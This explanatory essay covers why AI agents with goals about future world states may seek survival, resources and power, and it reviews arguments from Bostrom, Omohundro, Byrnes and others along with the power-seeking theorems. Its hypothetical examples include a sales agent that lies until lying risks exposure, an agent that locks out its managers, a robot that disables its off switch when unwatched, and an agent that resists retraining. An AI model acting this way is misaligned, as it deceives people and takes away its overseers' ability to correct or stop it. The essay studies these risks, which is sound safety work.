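# AI agents that care about future world states, and why instrumental convergence makes them dangerous

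## What does it mean for an AI agent to care about future world states?

An AI agent is a computer program that acts on its own to achieve some goal. It repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. Researchers in AI safety, the field that works on preventing serious harm from AI systems, regard agents as high-risk if they choose actions for the sake of how the world will be afterwards. These are usually called consequentialist agents. The concern about them is based on a claim called instrumental convergence, which holds that many of the same means would be useful to agents with very different aims, above all staying in operation and gaining power. Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, through resources, access, influence or continued operation. Testing the claim requires a more exact definition of an aim about the future, because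 in ordinary speech nearly every aim is about the future in some way.

### Plans, states and goals

Suppose a firm that sells coffee machines has monthly sales of $1 million in January. Its managers give an AI agent access to the firm's email, customer records and advertising budget, and tell it to raise sales over the year. The agent compares plans. A plan is a series of actions over time, such as calling every customer who has not ordered since the spring and offering a discount to those who complain about the price. A world state is how everything is at one moment. The state on 31 December includes the firm's monthly sales, but also what its customers believe, who holds the passwords and whether the managers still have jobs.

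A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of ideas about AI safety, gives the example of people going to the airport because they want to be in Oxford later, not because they like airports. The chain of goals can be long. Someone might make a chess move to win a game, win the game to win a tournament, and use the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk. For the sales agent, a list of customers' phone numbers is an instrumental goal. Here, "want" and "care" don't imply feelings. An agent cares about something for its own sake if that thing would affect which plan it chooses even if it led to nothing else.

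Agents also differ in time horizon, which is how far ahead they consider consequences. A person can plan seconds ahead, moving an arm to scratch their nose, or years ahead, studying chemistry to get into medical school. The horizon affects what an agent will sacrifice. If the sales agent looks no further than 31 December, it has no reason to avoid a huge December discount that merely pulls forward January's orders, because it doesn't care about the sales lost in January.

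### Ranking the end or ranking the whole course

The narrow meaning of "caring about the future" rests on a distinction that AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes drew in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021) between preferences over future states and all other preferences. An agent with preferences over future states chooses between two courses of action by comparing the worlds they would leave behind, either when the plan ends or, in the central cases, long after. With other kinds of preferences, the choice can depend on anything, including what happens while the plan is under way.

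A little notation makes the difference easier to see. U, for utility, is a rule that assigns a number to whatever stands in the brackets after it, with higher numbers for what the agent likes better. The letter s stands for a state of the world and T for a time after the plan has ended, so s_T is the state at that later time. An agent with a preference over future states has a utility of the form U(s_T). A history, h, is the entire sequence of states and actions:

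h = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …, s_T)

A history h is the sequence of world states and actions from start to end. Some agents care only about the final state, while others also care about how the world gets there and so have a utility function U(h). No agent knows for certain how a plan will turn out, so both kinds average U over the possible results, weighting each by its probability, and pick the plan with the highest average.

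An agent with U(s_T) is therefore indifferent between two plans that end in the same s_T, whatever happened along the way, while an agent with U(h) may prefer one. T doesn't have to be a single date. In a reply to a commenter, Byrnes counts an agent that cares about the years 3000 and 4000 as having preferences purely over future states, because moments during the plan play no big part in its decision.

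Byrnes's own illustration adapts a story by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A diner with a pineapple pizza pays a cent to swap it for a mushroom one, pays another cent to swap back, and keeps repeating this. If the diner cares about which pizza they end up eating, this is self-defeating, because each pair of swaps costs two cents and returns the same pizza. But if the diner has no interest in pizza and enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen and back, the swaps are cheap entertainment. The diner's behaviour fits a U(h) that counts the waiter's trips, but no U(s_T) that values money and pizza.

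### Four versions of the sales agent

Suppose the coffee-machine agent has found two plans. The honest one would bring monthly sales to $1.2 million by December. The other would bring them to $1.4 million, and it involves falsely telling ten large buyers that a rival's machines catch fire.

For the sales-only agent, U(s_T) is monthly sales in December. It chooses the lies because 1.4 is more than 1.2 and U counts only sales. It would stop lying if it expected the truth to come out by autumn and lose the firm orders, so it may look honest from outside for months. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) describes a similar change, in which algorithms built to maximise an objective turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". An agent that cares only about future states, like this one, is a pure consequentialist agent.

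The honest-sales agent cares about December's sales and also about not lying. We can write its preferences as the December figure minus a penalty for every lie in the history h. Suppose the dishonest plan brings in $1.4 million and takes ten lies. With a penalty of $30,000 a lie, it scores $1.1 million, and the agent chooses the honest plan. With a penalty of $10,000, it scores $1.3 million, and the agent lies. This is a mixed consequentialist agent, one that cares about future states and also about other things, such as which actions it takes. As the two penalties show, such agents vary widely, and being mixed doesn't by itself guarantee any particular behavior. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes, 2025) notes that people are mixed in this sense and have still invented rocket engines. Many pessimistic researchers expect powerful AI to be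 near the end of the range where preferences about the future are, in Byrnes's words, "the main event" and not just a tie-breaker.

The approval agent does not look ahead to December. At each point it takes the step it expects a manager to approve of most, then starts afresh. If the managers would object to slandering a rival, it never starts lying. This agent is easy to confuse with a much worse one. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026), Byrnes considers an agent that gets its reward when a supervisor presses an "approve" button. An agent that wants as many presses as possible could kidnap the supervisor's children and demand that the pressing never stop, instead of being helpful as one might hope. That agent has a goal about the future, which is to collect approval. The approval agent cares only about how the manager judges the current step, so it has no reason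 to arrange for easier judgements next month.

The imitator predicts what a skilled salesperson would do in the present situation and does that, without ranking anything. If the salespeople in its training data sometimes exaggerate, it will exaggerate about as often. Its behavior can still look purposeful because the people it imitates are purposeful. As Arbital points out, an AI that copies a human pursuing a goal must represent that pursuit somewhere inside itself.

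Which version a developer gets depends a good deal on the training. Imitative learning trains a system to predict, and so reproduce, what people say or do. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin by learning to predict the next piece of a text, then output their predictions. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes stresses how odd this is by human standards. A person who watches someone join a queue for ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream but joins it only if they want to, whereas a language model turns what it observes directly into behavior.

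In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system tries things out, code called the reward function scores them, and training makes the behaviour that earned a high score more likely. Training is outcome-based when the reward depends on the result of a task and not on how the system reached it. Scoring the coffee-machine agent on December's sales alone would be an example. However, the agent's goal can differ from what the training rewards. An agent that ends up with goals its developers or users did not intend is misaligned.

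Language models are now trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning. Byrnes argues in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) that imitation still contributes the most. A commenter there replies that reinforcement learning may add far less information but still shape the part that matters, the model's goals and dispositions. Imitation alone can also lead to goal-directed behavior. A model trained only to predict text may well continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat, and once it has tools that let it act, the same prediction can become an action aimed at getting warm.

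### Remaining in control and winding up in control

Byrnes drew the distinction to think about corrigible agents. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down, and neither resists shutdown nor seeks it. Byrnes argues that ranking future states, for instance by preferring futures in which humans are in charge, would not make an agent corrigible. An agent with that preference could take power away from people now and hand it back much later. Its plan would satisfy "the humans will ultimately wind up in control" but not "the humans will remain in control".

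In the coffee-machine firm, an agent that wants the managers to be in charge on 31 December could lock them out of every system in February, run the company as it likes, and return the passwords on 30 December. If U(s_T) depends only on who is in charge at the end, this plan scores as well as never locking them out. It may even score better if the agent thinks the managers would otherwise have lost the firm to a competitor in the summer. Similarly, Byrnes writes in the comments under *Foom & Doom 2* that a superintelligent AI wanting a certain person to end up with power might imprison that person somewhere safe, gather as much power as it can, and hand it over afterwards.

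Adding a requirement that on 31 December nobody remembers a lockout would not fix the ranking, because an agent could satisfy it by tampering with memories. "Remaining" describes a stretch of time, and a ranking of end states can capture it only through the traces it leaves. Human concepts often describe stretches of time. Byrnes's example is going to a football game, which includes the journey, the watching and what comes of it, and which no description of the world the next morning would capture. Byrnes hopes to build a corrigible agent around such concepts, though how to do so is a separate and harder problem.

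If the managers never try to overrule the agent all year, even a complete history may not show whether they were in control. That depends on what would have happened if they had tried, and h records only what did happen. A commenter on the 2021 post argued that being able to turn an AI off is a fact about cause and effect across possible cases. Rewarding an agent for histories in which the button and the shutdown go together would, the commenter said, only give it an incentive to manipulate whether anyone presses the button. Byrnes largely agreed, answering that the concept of control in the proposal would itself have to involve causes and counterfactuals. So U(h), read as a score for the actual course of events, is a step towards what people mean by control but probably doesn't capture all of it.

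### Morality, planning and consciousness

In ethics, consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Byrnes uses the term to describe an AI agent's final preferences, with no claim about right and wrong. The standard example is an agent that wants the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible. A person can reject consequentialism as a moral theory and still study consequentialist agents.

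Caring about future world states is different from being able to plan. The honest-sales agent could plan just as well as the sales-only agent, and would use some of that skill to find ways to sell machines without lying. The literature sometimes blurs this distinction by using "consequentialist" for both. Arbital uses it for the planning skill itself, which is choosing actions because of their predicted results. By that standard a chess program qualifies within the game, since it picks moves by where they lead many turns later. The two uses overlap, because an agent can hardly act on preferences about the future without some ability to predict it, but planning skill concerns how an agent finds its plans, while its preferences concern what it wants from them.

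The chess program also shows that consciousness is irrelevant here, since we can predict that it will win without supposing that it experiences anything. A player facing a much stronger program can predict its win more easily than any single move. Arbital also considers processes that only behave as if they had a goal. Natural selection has no mind and no picture of the future, yet it produced spiders whose webs catch prey. A system that learned the video game Pong by reinforcement may not predict what moving the paddle will do, and may just repeat what won before. Such processes differ from agents that forecast results in how they respond when circumstances change. When humans started using birth control, natural selection did not adjust, and human bodies and drives stayed suited to the old conditions. An agent that forecasts results would have revised its plan.

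### The quarrel over the word

Several commenters think Byrnes defines "consequentialist" too narrowly. One objected to the original post that "humans will remain in control" is a statement about the future, so an agent that pursues it is pursuing a future state. Another argued that what happens during a plan is as much a consequence of choosing it as what happens afterwards. On this commenter's definition, a preference is consequentialist if it depends on how an agent behaves only through the effects on the world, whether during the plan or after it. A preference about the machinery itself, such as wanting one particular number inside a neural network to be as high as possible, is not consequentialist. Under this definition, the honest-sales agent is as consequentialist as the sales-only one.

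The wide definition is consistent and closer to how many people would use the word, but it rules out very little behaviour. Whatever an agent does, some utility function rates that exact history above all others, a point that the research group AI Impacts makes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* and credits to the AI researcher Rohin Shah. For example, if U(h) is 1 for the history that in fact occurred and 0 for every other, an agent that only wiggles its arm is a perfect maximiser. We therefore learn nothing about whether an agent is dangerous from knowing that it has some U(h). The argument about survival and power requires a real restriction, which U(s_T) provides.

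The boundary is still less clear than the notation suggests. When the argument resumed in 2025 under *Foom & Doom 2*, one critic said that wanting the world to keep a certain property continuously is consequentialist in any useful sense, because the agent chooses its actions mainly for their results, most of which lie far in the future. On this view, a utility over end states alone is a simplification that works well when value adds up over time, so that the long future outweighs the present. Another critic proposed that Byrnes use a new word, "farfuturepumping". Byrnes thought "consequentialism" already fitted and saw no need to replace it unless someone could show that it misleads. The boundary matters because it may affect how far instrumental convergence applies. Earlier in the same thread, Byrnes had argued that a desire for people to hold power continuously is not just about the distant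 future, and so does not imply instrumental convergence, or at least not every part of it at full strength.

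## Why do goals about the future make survival, resources and power useful?

An agent that ranks future states has an interest in everything that could change how the world turns out, including what happens to the agent itself. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro built an argument about advanced AI on this point in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2008, transcript 2009), he gave the example of a robot that plays chess. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, the robot would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. Even without a fear of death, it would give a very low score to any action that lets someone turn it off, because it can't play chess while it is off.

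Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear in any sufficiently advanced system unless someone explicitly counteracted them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its present name. He thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. People have no drive to fill in their tax returns, but they do it because the trouble from not doing it would get in the way of most other things they want. Bostrom's thesis is that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. That agents are likely to pursue these means because they are useful is a further claim, which the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) disputes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

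The reasoning is short in the notation U(s_T). Suppose an agent, with the abilities it has now, can bring about any end state in a set A. With more time, money or skill it could bring about all of those and some others as well, which together make up a larger set B. Everything in A is also in B, so

best U(s_T) in B ≥ best U(s_T) in A

whatever U happens to be. What the agent wants never enters the argument, which is why the same means can suit agents that have nothing else in common. But the sign means "at least as good as" and not "better than", so an agent that can already get all it wants gains nothing from the larger set. Moving from A to B may also cost something. Most of the disagreement about instrumental convergence is over how often these limits matter.

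### Bostrom's five means

Bostrom lists five convergent instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. They depend on somewhat different features of a goal about the future.

Self-preservation is useful to an agent when its goal lies in the future and it can help bring that goal about. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot on its way to buy coffee would dodge a truck without any survival instinct, as long as it could work out that being hit would stop it from delivering the coffee. If being hit got the coffee delivered, the same robot might step in front of the truck more readily than a person would. Survival in the ordinary sense also matters less to software that can copy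 itself, because what it needs is for something with its goal to keep working.

For this reason Bostrom considers keeping one's goals more basic than staying alive. An agent judges the future by its current goal, but its later actions will follow whatever goal it has then. Suppose the sales-only agent learns that the managers will retrain it in June to care only about reducing complaints, and it expects December's sales to be $1 million with the retraining and $1.2 million without it. Its current U counts only sales, so it judges the retraining to be a loss of $200,000. The agent protects only its final goals in this way, since it will revise its instrumental goals whenever it learns something new.

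An agent sometimes has reason to change even its final goals. It might make itself truly vengeful and let others inspect the change, because attackers are deterred when they can see that it would retaliate. It might adopt honesty as a final goal so that partners will trust it enough to make deals. It might delete part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and will almost never affect a decision. Omohundro and Bostrom both discuss such cases, and in most of them the agent changes its goal because the change serves the goal it already has.

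Better thinking helps when many of the choices that affect the goal still lie ahead. Omohundro points out that a more efficient algorithm improves an agent's performance for the rest of its existence, so the improvement is worth more to an agent with a long time horizon. If the sales agent spends a week in January studying its customers, it can improve eleven months of phone calls, but the same week at the end of December would be wasted. Knowledge that will never change a decision is worthless to an agent that doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, which needs less intelligence once its larva has found a suitable rock and attached itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

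Technology is useful for goals that require turning one thing into another, such as steel into paperclips or computing time into digits of pi. But whether a particular technology helps depends on whose goals we consider. Mechanical looms produced cloth more efficiently, but handloom weavers had good instrumental reasons to oppose them, because the looms made their skills worthless.

Resources matter most when a goal can always be achieved a little better. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* argues that an agent will want every available joule of energy if, for each plan it could follow, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. Making paperclips or diamonds meets this condition, and so, less obviously, does keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible. If a fortress around the button makes success 99.9 percent likely, the energy of one more star might make it 99.99 percent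 likely. Bostrom applies the same idea to an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again, check them against the specification and then check the checking equipment, and it would keep gathering resources for this as long as it could do so without sacrificing anything it cared about.

That condition excludes many agents. An agent without easy ways to acquire resources, or one whose competitors have already taken them, may find that trying to get more isn't worth the effort. But Bostrom expects a superintelligent agent, one far more capable than people, to gather resources almost without limit if it has no rivals and can build spacecraft that copy themselves. Such an agent would only have to build one probe to get a large part of the universe. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use the rest for defences and for computers to work out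 how best to run the planet.

### The off switch in numbers

Suppose a robot in the coffee-machine firm's warehouse wants one thing, which is for a certain crate to be on a lorry at five o'clock. Success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. If the robot keeps running, it succeeds with probability 0.9. But there is a 0.3 chance that a guard will switch it off first, and then the crate stays where it is. The robot can leave the switch alone or disable it:

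leave the switch: 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63

disable the switch: 0.9

Disabling the switch raises the robot's chance of success by 0.27, which is the 0.3 chance of a shutdown multiplied by the 0.9 chance of success without one. The calculation doesn't depend on the crate, so a robot watering the firm's plants would gain just as much if it had the same two probabilities.

This calculation assumes that disabling the switch takes no effort, always works and goes unnoticed. If there is a chance d that the guard catches the robot disabling the switch and shuts it down at once, disabling scores 0.9 × (1 − d), which is less than 0.63 when d is above 0.3. A closely watched robot may therefore leave the switch alone because that scores higher, which is also why an unwatched robot disables it. The result also depends on what happens after a shutdown. If the guard would replace the robot with a newer one that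 succeeds 95 percent of the time, leaving the switch alone scores 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.915, which is better than disabling it. The robot would score even higher, 0.95, by pressing the switch itself, so it would seek its own shutdown and wouldn't be corrigible either.

The time horizon also changes the result. Suppose the guard never comes round before three o'clock, and the robot cares only about where the crate is at noon. An afternoon shutdown can't affect that, so both plans have the same chance of success, and any effort needed to disable the switch is a reason to leave it alone. The approval agent, which looks only at its current step, has an even shorter horizon. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the converse point that if a goal needs the agent to keep operating for some time, an earlier shutdown necessarily means the goal is achieved less fully, whatever other agents would want.

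Now suppose the robot is a mixed consequentialist agent that wants the crate on the lorry but also dislikes the act of disabling switches, by an amount c. Disabling the switch scores 0.9 − c, and leaving it alone scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the robot disables the switch if c is below 0.27 and leaves it alone if c is above 0.27. But a dislike that is strong enough in one situation may be too weak in another. A robot with a c of 0.4 leaves the switch alone when the chance of a shutdown is 0.3. If that chance rises to 0.6, leaving the switch alone scores only 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, while disabling it still scores 0.5, so the robot disables it. The same thing happens if the crate becomes ten times as important to the robot while the dislike stays the same.

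Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, stresses that an agent may have many final goals, including respect for what people want, and that it has reason on balance to preserve itself only if doing so serves all those goals taken together. Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about when agents will prevent their own shutdown. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the shutdown button, only about what follows. In the warehouse, this means setting c to zero.

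### Why harm to people needs no malice

The guard matters to the warehouse robot's calculation only because of a 0.3 chance of interference. The calculation doesn't include the guard's welfare, and the robot has no wish to harm the guard. Similarly, the sales-only agent slanders a rival firm because the rival's good reputation reduces the agent's orders, not because it is hostile to the rival.

People also have things that other agents could use. They own land, energy, factories and computers, and their bodies are made of matter. Bostrom observes in a footnote that humans might be threats to an agent with an unusual final goal and "certainly constitute physical resources". If the agent's goal gives no weight to people, removing the threat and taking the resources don't in themselves set back that goal, though they may be difficult or provoke resistance. Another page on the book's website,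 *Instrumental Convergence*, adds that people could build a second superintelligent AI, which might compete with the first for resources or destroy it. The first AI would then want to prevent this quickly, because it doesn't control when the rival might appear.

Cooperation can also be an instrumental goal. An agent that depends on people for electricity and repairs has a reason to keep them friendly. Bostrom argues that this is dangerous because the agent's good behaviour lasts only as long as the dependence. An AI calculating the digits of pi might serve its makers well for years because that gets it more computers, then turn on them as soon as it expected to calculate more digits without them. Similarly, according to Arbital, buying steel from people yields more paperclips than doing nothing, but it probably doesn't yield the most if the agent can seize all the steel at little risk.

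The strength of this argument depends on how capable we assume the agent is. The website describes a hypothetical superintelligent AI that conceals its intentions, plants hidden copies of itself, and builds factories it can run without human help. Its writers came up with these strategies by asking what they would do in the AI's position. That is a reasonable way to find plans that would work, but it doesn't show how likely an AI is to be able to carry them out. If people can easily stop an agent, obeying them can be the better way for it to achieve its goals.

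### Predicting an agent whose goal nobody knows

Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would do. Its designers may know what goal they gave it, or it may be a copy of a person's mind and inherit that person's motives. Where neither applies, we can still use instrumental convergence to predict some of the agent's means without knowing its ends.

Arbital illustrates this with a traveller who lands on a distant planet and finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. The traveller can't tell whether it makes cars or computers, but can still guess that somebody built it for a purpose, because moving materials and energy efficiently is useful for a great many goals. Similarly, the best ways of making paperclips and diamonds may be almost the same in the early steps, such as getting power to the site, even though they differ at the end.

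Such predictions cover kinds of action but not their details. Bostrom thinks they become more reliable as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice which means would help it. By Arbital's rough test, a strategy is convergent if it seems to be favoured by at least 90 percent of the utility functions that a short computer program could express and an agent could practically pursue. The threshold is arbitrary, and applying the test takes judgement because nobody has counted these utility functions. The predictions only describe what agents would do by default. An agent that has a modest task and also wants to affect the world as little as possible would be an exception, but Arbital claims that somebody would have to build such an agent on purpose.

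According to Arbital, one also has to compare a means with the best alternatives, not just with doing nothing, to show that it is convergent. Paying someone $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco is a better way of getting there than doing nothing, but it isn't sensible when another seller charges $400.

### Does gaining resources promote almost any goal?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin turns a similar observation into an objection. He accepts that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something when doing it "promotes" one of its goals. On this view, Bostrom's argument needs the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. That premise is less obvious than it sounds, because its truth depends on what counts as promoting a goal.

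It is natural to say that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Sharadin tests several on an imaginary academic called Artie. If the baseline is what would happen if Artie did nothing, then doing nothing can never promote anything, even when a job application will succeed only if Artie leaves it alone. The chance of success just before the action is also a poor baseline. In one example, Artie will probably publish regularly, which gives a 95 percent chance of tenure, but might publish only occasionally, which gives a 75 percent chance. There is also a small chance that Artie will publish nothing and almost certainly fail. Averaged over what Artie is likely to do, the chance of tenure at the start is about 91 percent. Publishing occasionally would lower it to 75 percent, so this baseline absurdly implies that publishing occasionally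 works against tenure.

Sharadin responds that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. Almost any agent does better by acquiring extreme resources than by acquiring none. That should worry us only if agents often face a choice between those two, and Sharadin suggests, half seriously, that we could prevent this by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. A preference for extreme over moderate resources would be dangerous in many more situations, but for many goals extreme resources are no better than moderate ones. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now can do so as easily with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class would fail by becoming a billionaire.

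On a second philosophical account of promotion, an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. Sharadin argues that this doesn't help Bostrom's case either, because a world in which an agent owns more things doesn't, for that reason alone, contain more counted grains of sand. But this account seems to imply that preparation never promotes a goal. For example, having a full tank of petrol doesn't make the world more like one in which the driver has arrived. Sharadin notes that defenders of the account usually combine it with one based on probability, which brings back the comparison between alternatives.

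A consequentialist agent ranks its plans against each other, so it doesn't need to settle what "promote" means. This answers part of the objection. The warehouse robot compares disabling its switch with leaving it alone, and any agent that knows it has a switch and could disable it faces the same choice. The objection is stronger for resources, because the agent can choose from a range of moderate plans, and the best of them may be good enough.

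Sharadin also discusses open-ended goals, such as calculating ever more digits of pi. Sharadin grants that extreme resources would help with these goals, but says that trying to get them is hard and can go badly wrong. Suppose an agent has a 0.98 chance of achieving its goal with a moderate budget and a 0.999 chance with vast wealth. If seeking the wealth carries a 5 percent risk that people notice and stop the agent for good, its overall chance of success with that plan is about 0.95, so it does better with the moderate budget. If the risk is only 1 percent, the chance is about 0.989, and seeking the wealth is the better plan. Whether an agent seeks extreme resources therefore depends on how capable it is as well as on what it wants, and Sharadin's point about the difficulty of gaining resources is less reassuring the more capable the agent becomes.

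The claim that almost any goal makes extreme resources useful is too strong if it includes goals such as getting some gum or earning a middle-class income. The argument works best for goals that reach far into the future and have no natural limit, or goals where the agent can always gain by becoming more certain of success. Bostrom gives no argument that most goals are like this, and trying to prove such a claim takes mathematics.

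### Does an agent have reason to keep its goals?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, challenge one item on Bostrom's list. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that gives up its goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because it acts on the goal while it has it, and afterwards the goal is no longer its own.

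A critic commenting on Southan's post about the paper illustrated this with Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless Marian presses a "goal preserve" button on day one, the goal will be gone on day two. Marian paints all day, doesn't press the button, and spends the second day doing something else. On Southan's view, Marian is never instrumentally irrational. The critic replied that Marian is irrational when deciding not to press the button, because Marian still wants a blue wall then and knows there won't be one without the button. The paper anticipates this reply and answers that the failure to paint the wall happens only after Marian has stopped wanting it painted. The critic thought this missed the point, because neglecting a necessary means is what makes someone irrational, whether or not they still want the end by the time it fails to come about.

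The argument resembles an older dispute in philosophy. On one view of rationality, a person who wants an end but won't take the necessary means can restore consistency by taking the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* points out that these options don't seem equally rational.

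Much of the disagreement about Marian goes away once we say which ranking Marian applies to the future. Marian's day-one ranking gives a blue wall 1 and a half-painted wall 0, so if Marian judges both days by that ranking, pressing the button is clearly the better plan. If Marian instead judges each day by the goal held on that day, there is no reason to press it. Several commenters took the first kind of agent to be what people in AI safety mean by an agent with a goal. One added that the second kind would behave strangely, because if it could rewrite itself, it would want to adopt very easy goals. Southan denied that the argument assumes the second kind of agent or predicts what an agent will do, and said its only conclusion is that abandoning a goal breaks no rule of instrumental rationality.

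Consequentialist agents, as defined here, judge the future by their current ranking, so they have a reason to protect that ranking. Other kinds of agents can be good at choosing means without having this reason, as the timing objection brings out. Southan concedes that keeping a goal normally makes achieving it more likely, and that AI systems will plausibly have preferences that lead them to preserve their goals. But Bostrom's thesis is supposed to hold for minds unlike any we know, and an argument that has to assume such preferences covers fewer of them. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* provides some support for Bostrom from decision theory, finding that rational agents whose desires were picked at random would still lean towards preserving them, though other considerations can outweigh this tendency.

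## Has it been proved that most goals favour gaining power?

Researchers have proved several theorems of this kind, each within a simplified model of an agent and its surroundings. Few people dispute the mathematics, but there is disagreement about how far it applies to AI systems that someone might build.

Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, lists four sets of results, the earliest by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in *Formalizing convergent instrumental goals* (2015). Their model divides the world into regions, and at each step the agent decides how to divide its resources among them. Suppose the agent cares only about the factories in one region, and a forest covers another. If clearing the forest uses 10 units of energy and yields 15, the agent gains 5 units for its factories and has no reason to spare the trees. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will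 artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that the model assumes particular rules for how regions change and resources grow, so it gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

### States, rewards and patience

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general result, using Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning. Each process has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state based only on the present state and the action. A reward function R gives every state a number, and a policy specifies what the agent does in each state.

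The agent wants the largest total reward, but a reward may count for less the further ahead it lies. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less:

R(s_0) + γR(s_1) + γ²R(s_2) + …

A reward three steps away counts for an eighth of its value when γ is 0.5 and 97 percent when γ is 0.99, so the discount factor acts as a time horizon. If γ is very close to 1 and the agent eventually settles somewhere for good, the rewards from staying there forever outweigh those collected on the way. The agent's utility is then close to the form U(s_T).

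Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the reward an agent could obtain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*_R(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s when its reward function is R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. A state has high power if an agent in it could do well at many different goals.

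### A robot with four places to end up

Suppose a robot stands in a doorway. It can switch itself off for good or enter a hallway that leads to three rooms. From the hallway it must enter one of the rooms on the next step, and it stays there for ever. We don't know the robot's reward function, so we draw each state's reward independently at random, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely.

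If the robot is very patient, with γ close to 1, the single step in the hallway hardly matters. The robot heads for whichever of the four permanent states (off and the three rooms) has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to have it, so off is best for 1/4 of reward functions, and the robot avoids it for the other 3/4.

If the robot is very impatient, with γ close to 0, it cares only about the next state and not the rooms further ahead. The next state is either off or the hallway, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the robot avoids off for only 1/2 of reward functions.

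We can also work out what happens in between. Multiply both totals by 1 − γ to make them easier to compare. Off is then worth its own reward, and the hallway is worth

(1 − γ) × (reward of the hallway) + γ × (reward of the best room)

A random number between 0 and 1 falls below any x in that range with probability x, so the chance that off is worth less than the hallway equals the hallway's average worth. The hallway's own reward averages 1/2, and the best of three random rewards averages 3/4, so the chance is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4. With γ = 0.5, the robot avoids off for 62.5 percent of reward functions.

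By the definition above, off has a power of 1/2 and the hallway a power of 3/4, whatever γ is. The impatient robot would gain as much power as the patient one by entering the hallway, but it chooses off for half of reward functions because the benefits of power only come later. Adding rooms widens the gap between how often the two robots avoid off. With 99 rooms, the very patient robot avoids off for 99 percent of reward functions, while the very impatient one still avoids it for half.

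The same effect has been seen in computer chess. Programmers had a chess engine assign a random value to every position and play against itself at different search depths. The version that searched deeper consistently won. A branch with more positions at its end is more likely to contain the highest random value, so deeper search led the engine to moves that kept many legal moves open, which is also useful in ordinary chess.

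### What "most reward functions" means

The figure of 3/4 assumes that we draw the rewards independently from one distribution. To avoid that assumption, Turner and colleagues start with any reward function and consider every way of assigning its rewards to the states. Suppose the off state has a reward of 10 and the rooms have 3, 2 and 1, so that a very patient robot switches itself off. There are 24 ways to assign these four rewards. The off state gets the 10 in six of them, and in the other 18 the robot goes to a room.

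In their definition, "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, in every such family of rearrangements, at least as many members strictly favour the first action as strictly favour the second. Equal numbers are enough, and indifferent members are not counted.

The proof uses a symmetry. If a reward function makes off strictly the best permanent state, swapping the rewards of off and the first room makes that room strictly the best. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour the first room as favour off. The same swap works with the second and third rooms, which is why the ratio is three to one. The original paper left open whether more swaps always guarantee a stronger tendency. Turner later showed that with n swaps of this kind, at least n out of every n + 1 rearrangements favour the larger side or are indifferent.

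How widely the theorems apply depends on the discount factor, γ. Turner and colleagues prove the result for every γ only when one action leads to a region that contains a relabelled copy of everything the other action offers, step for step. The hallway doesn't meet this condition, because reaching a room takes one step longer than switching off. When γ = 1, the agent maximises its average reward per step, so only the places where it can stay or circulate for ever matter, and many more environments qualify.

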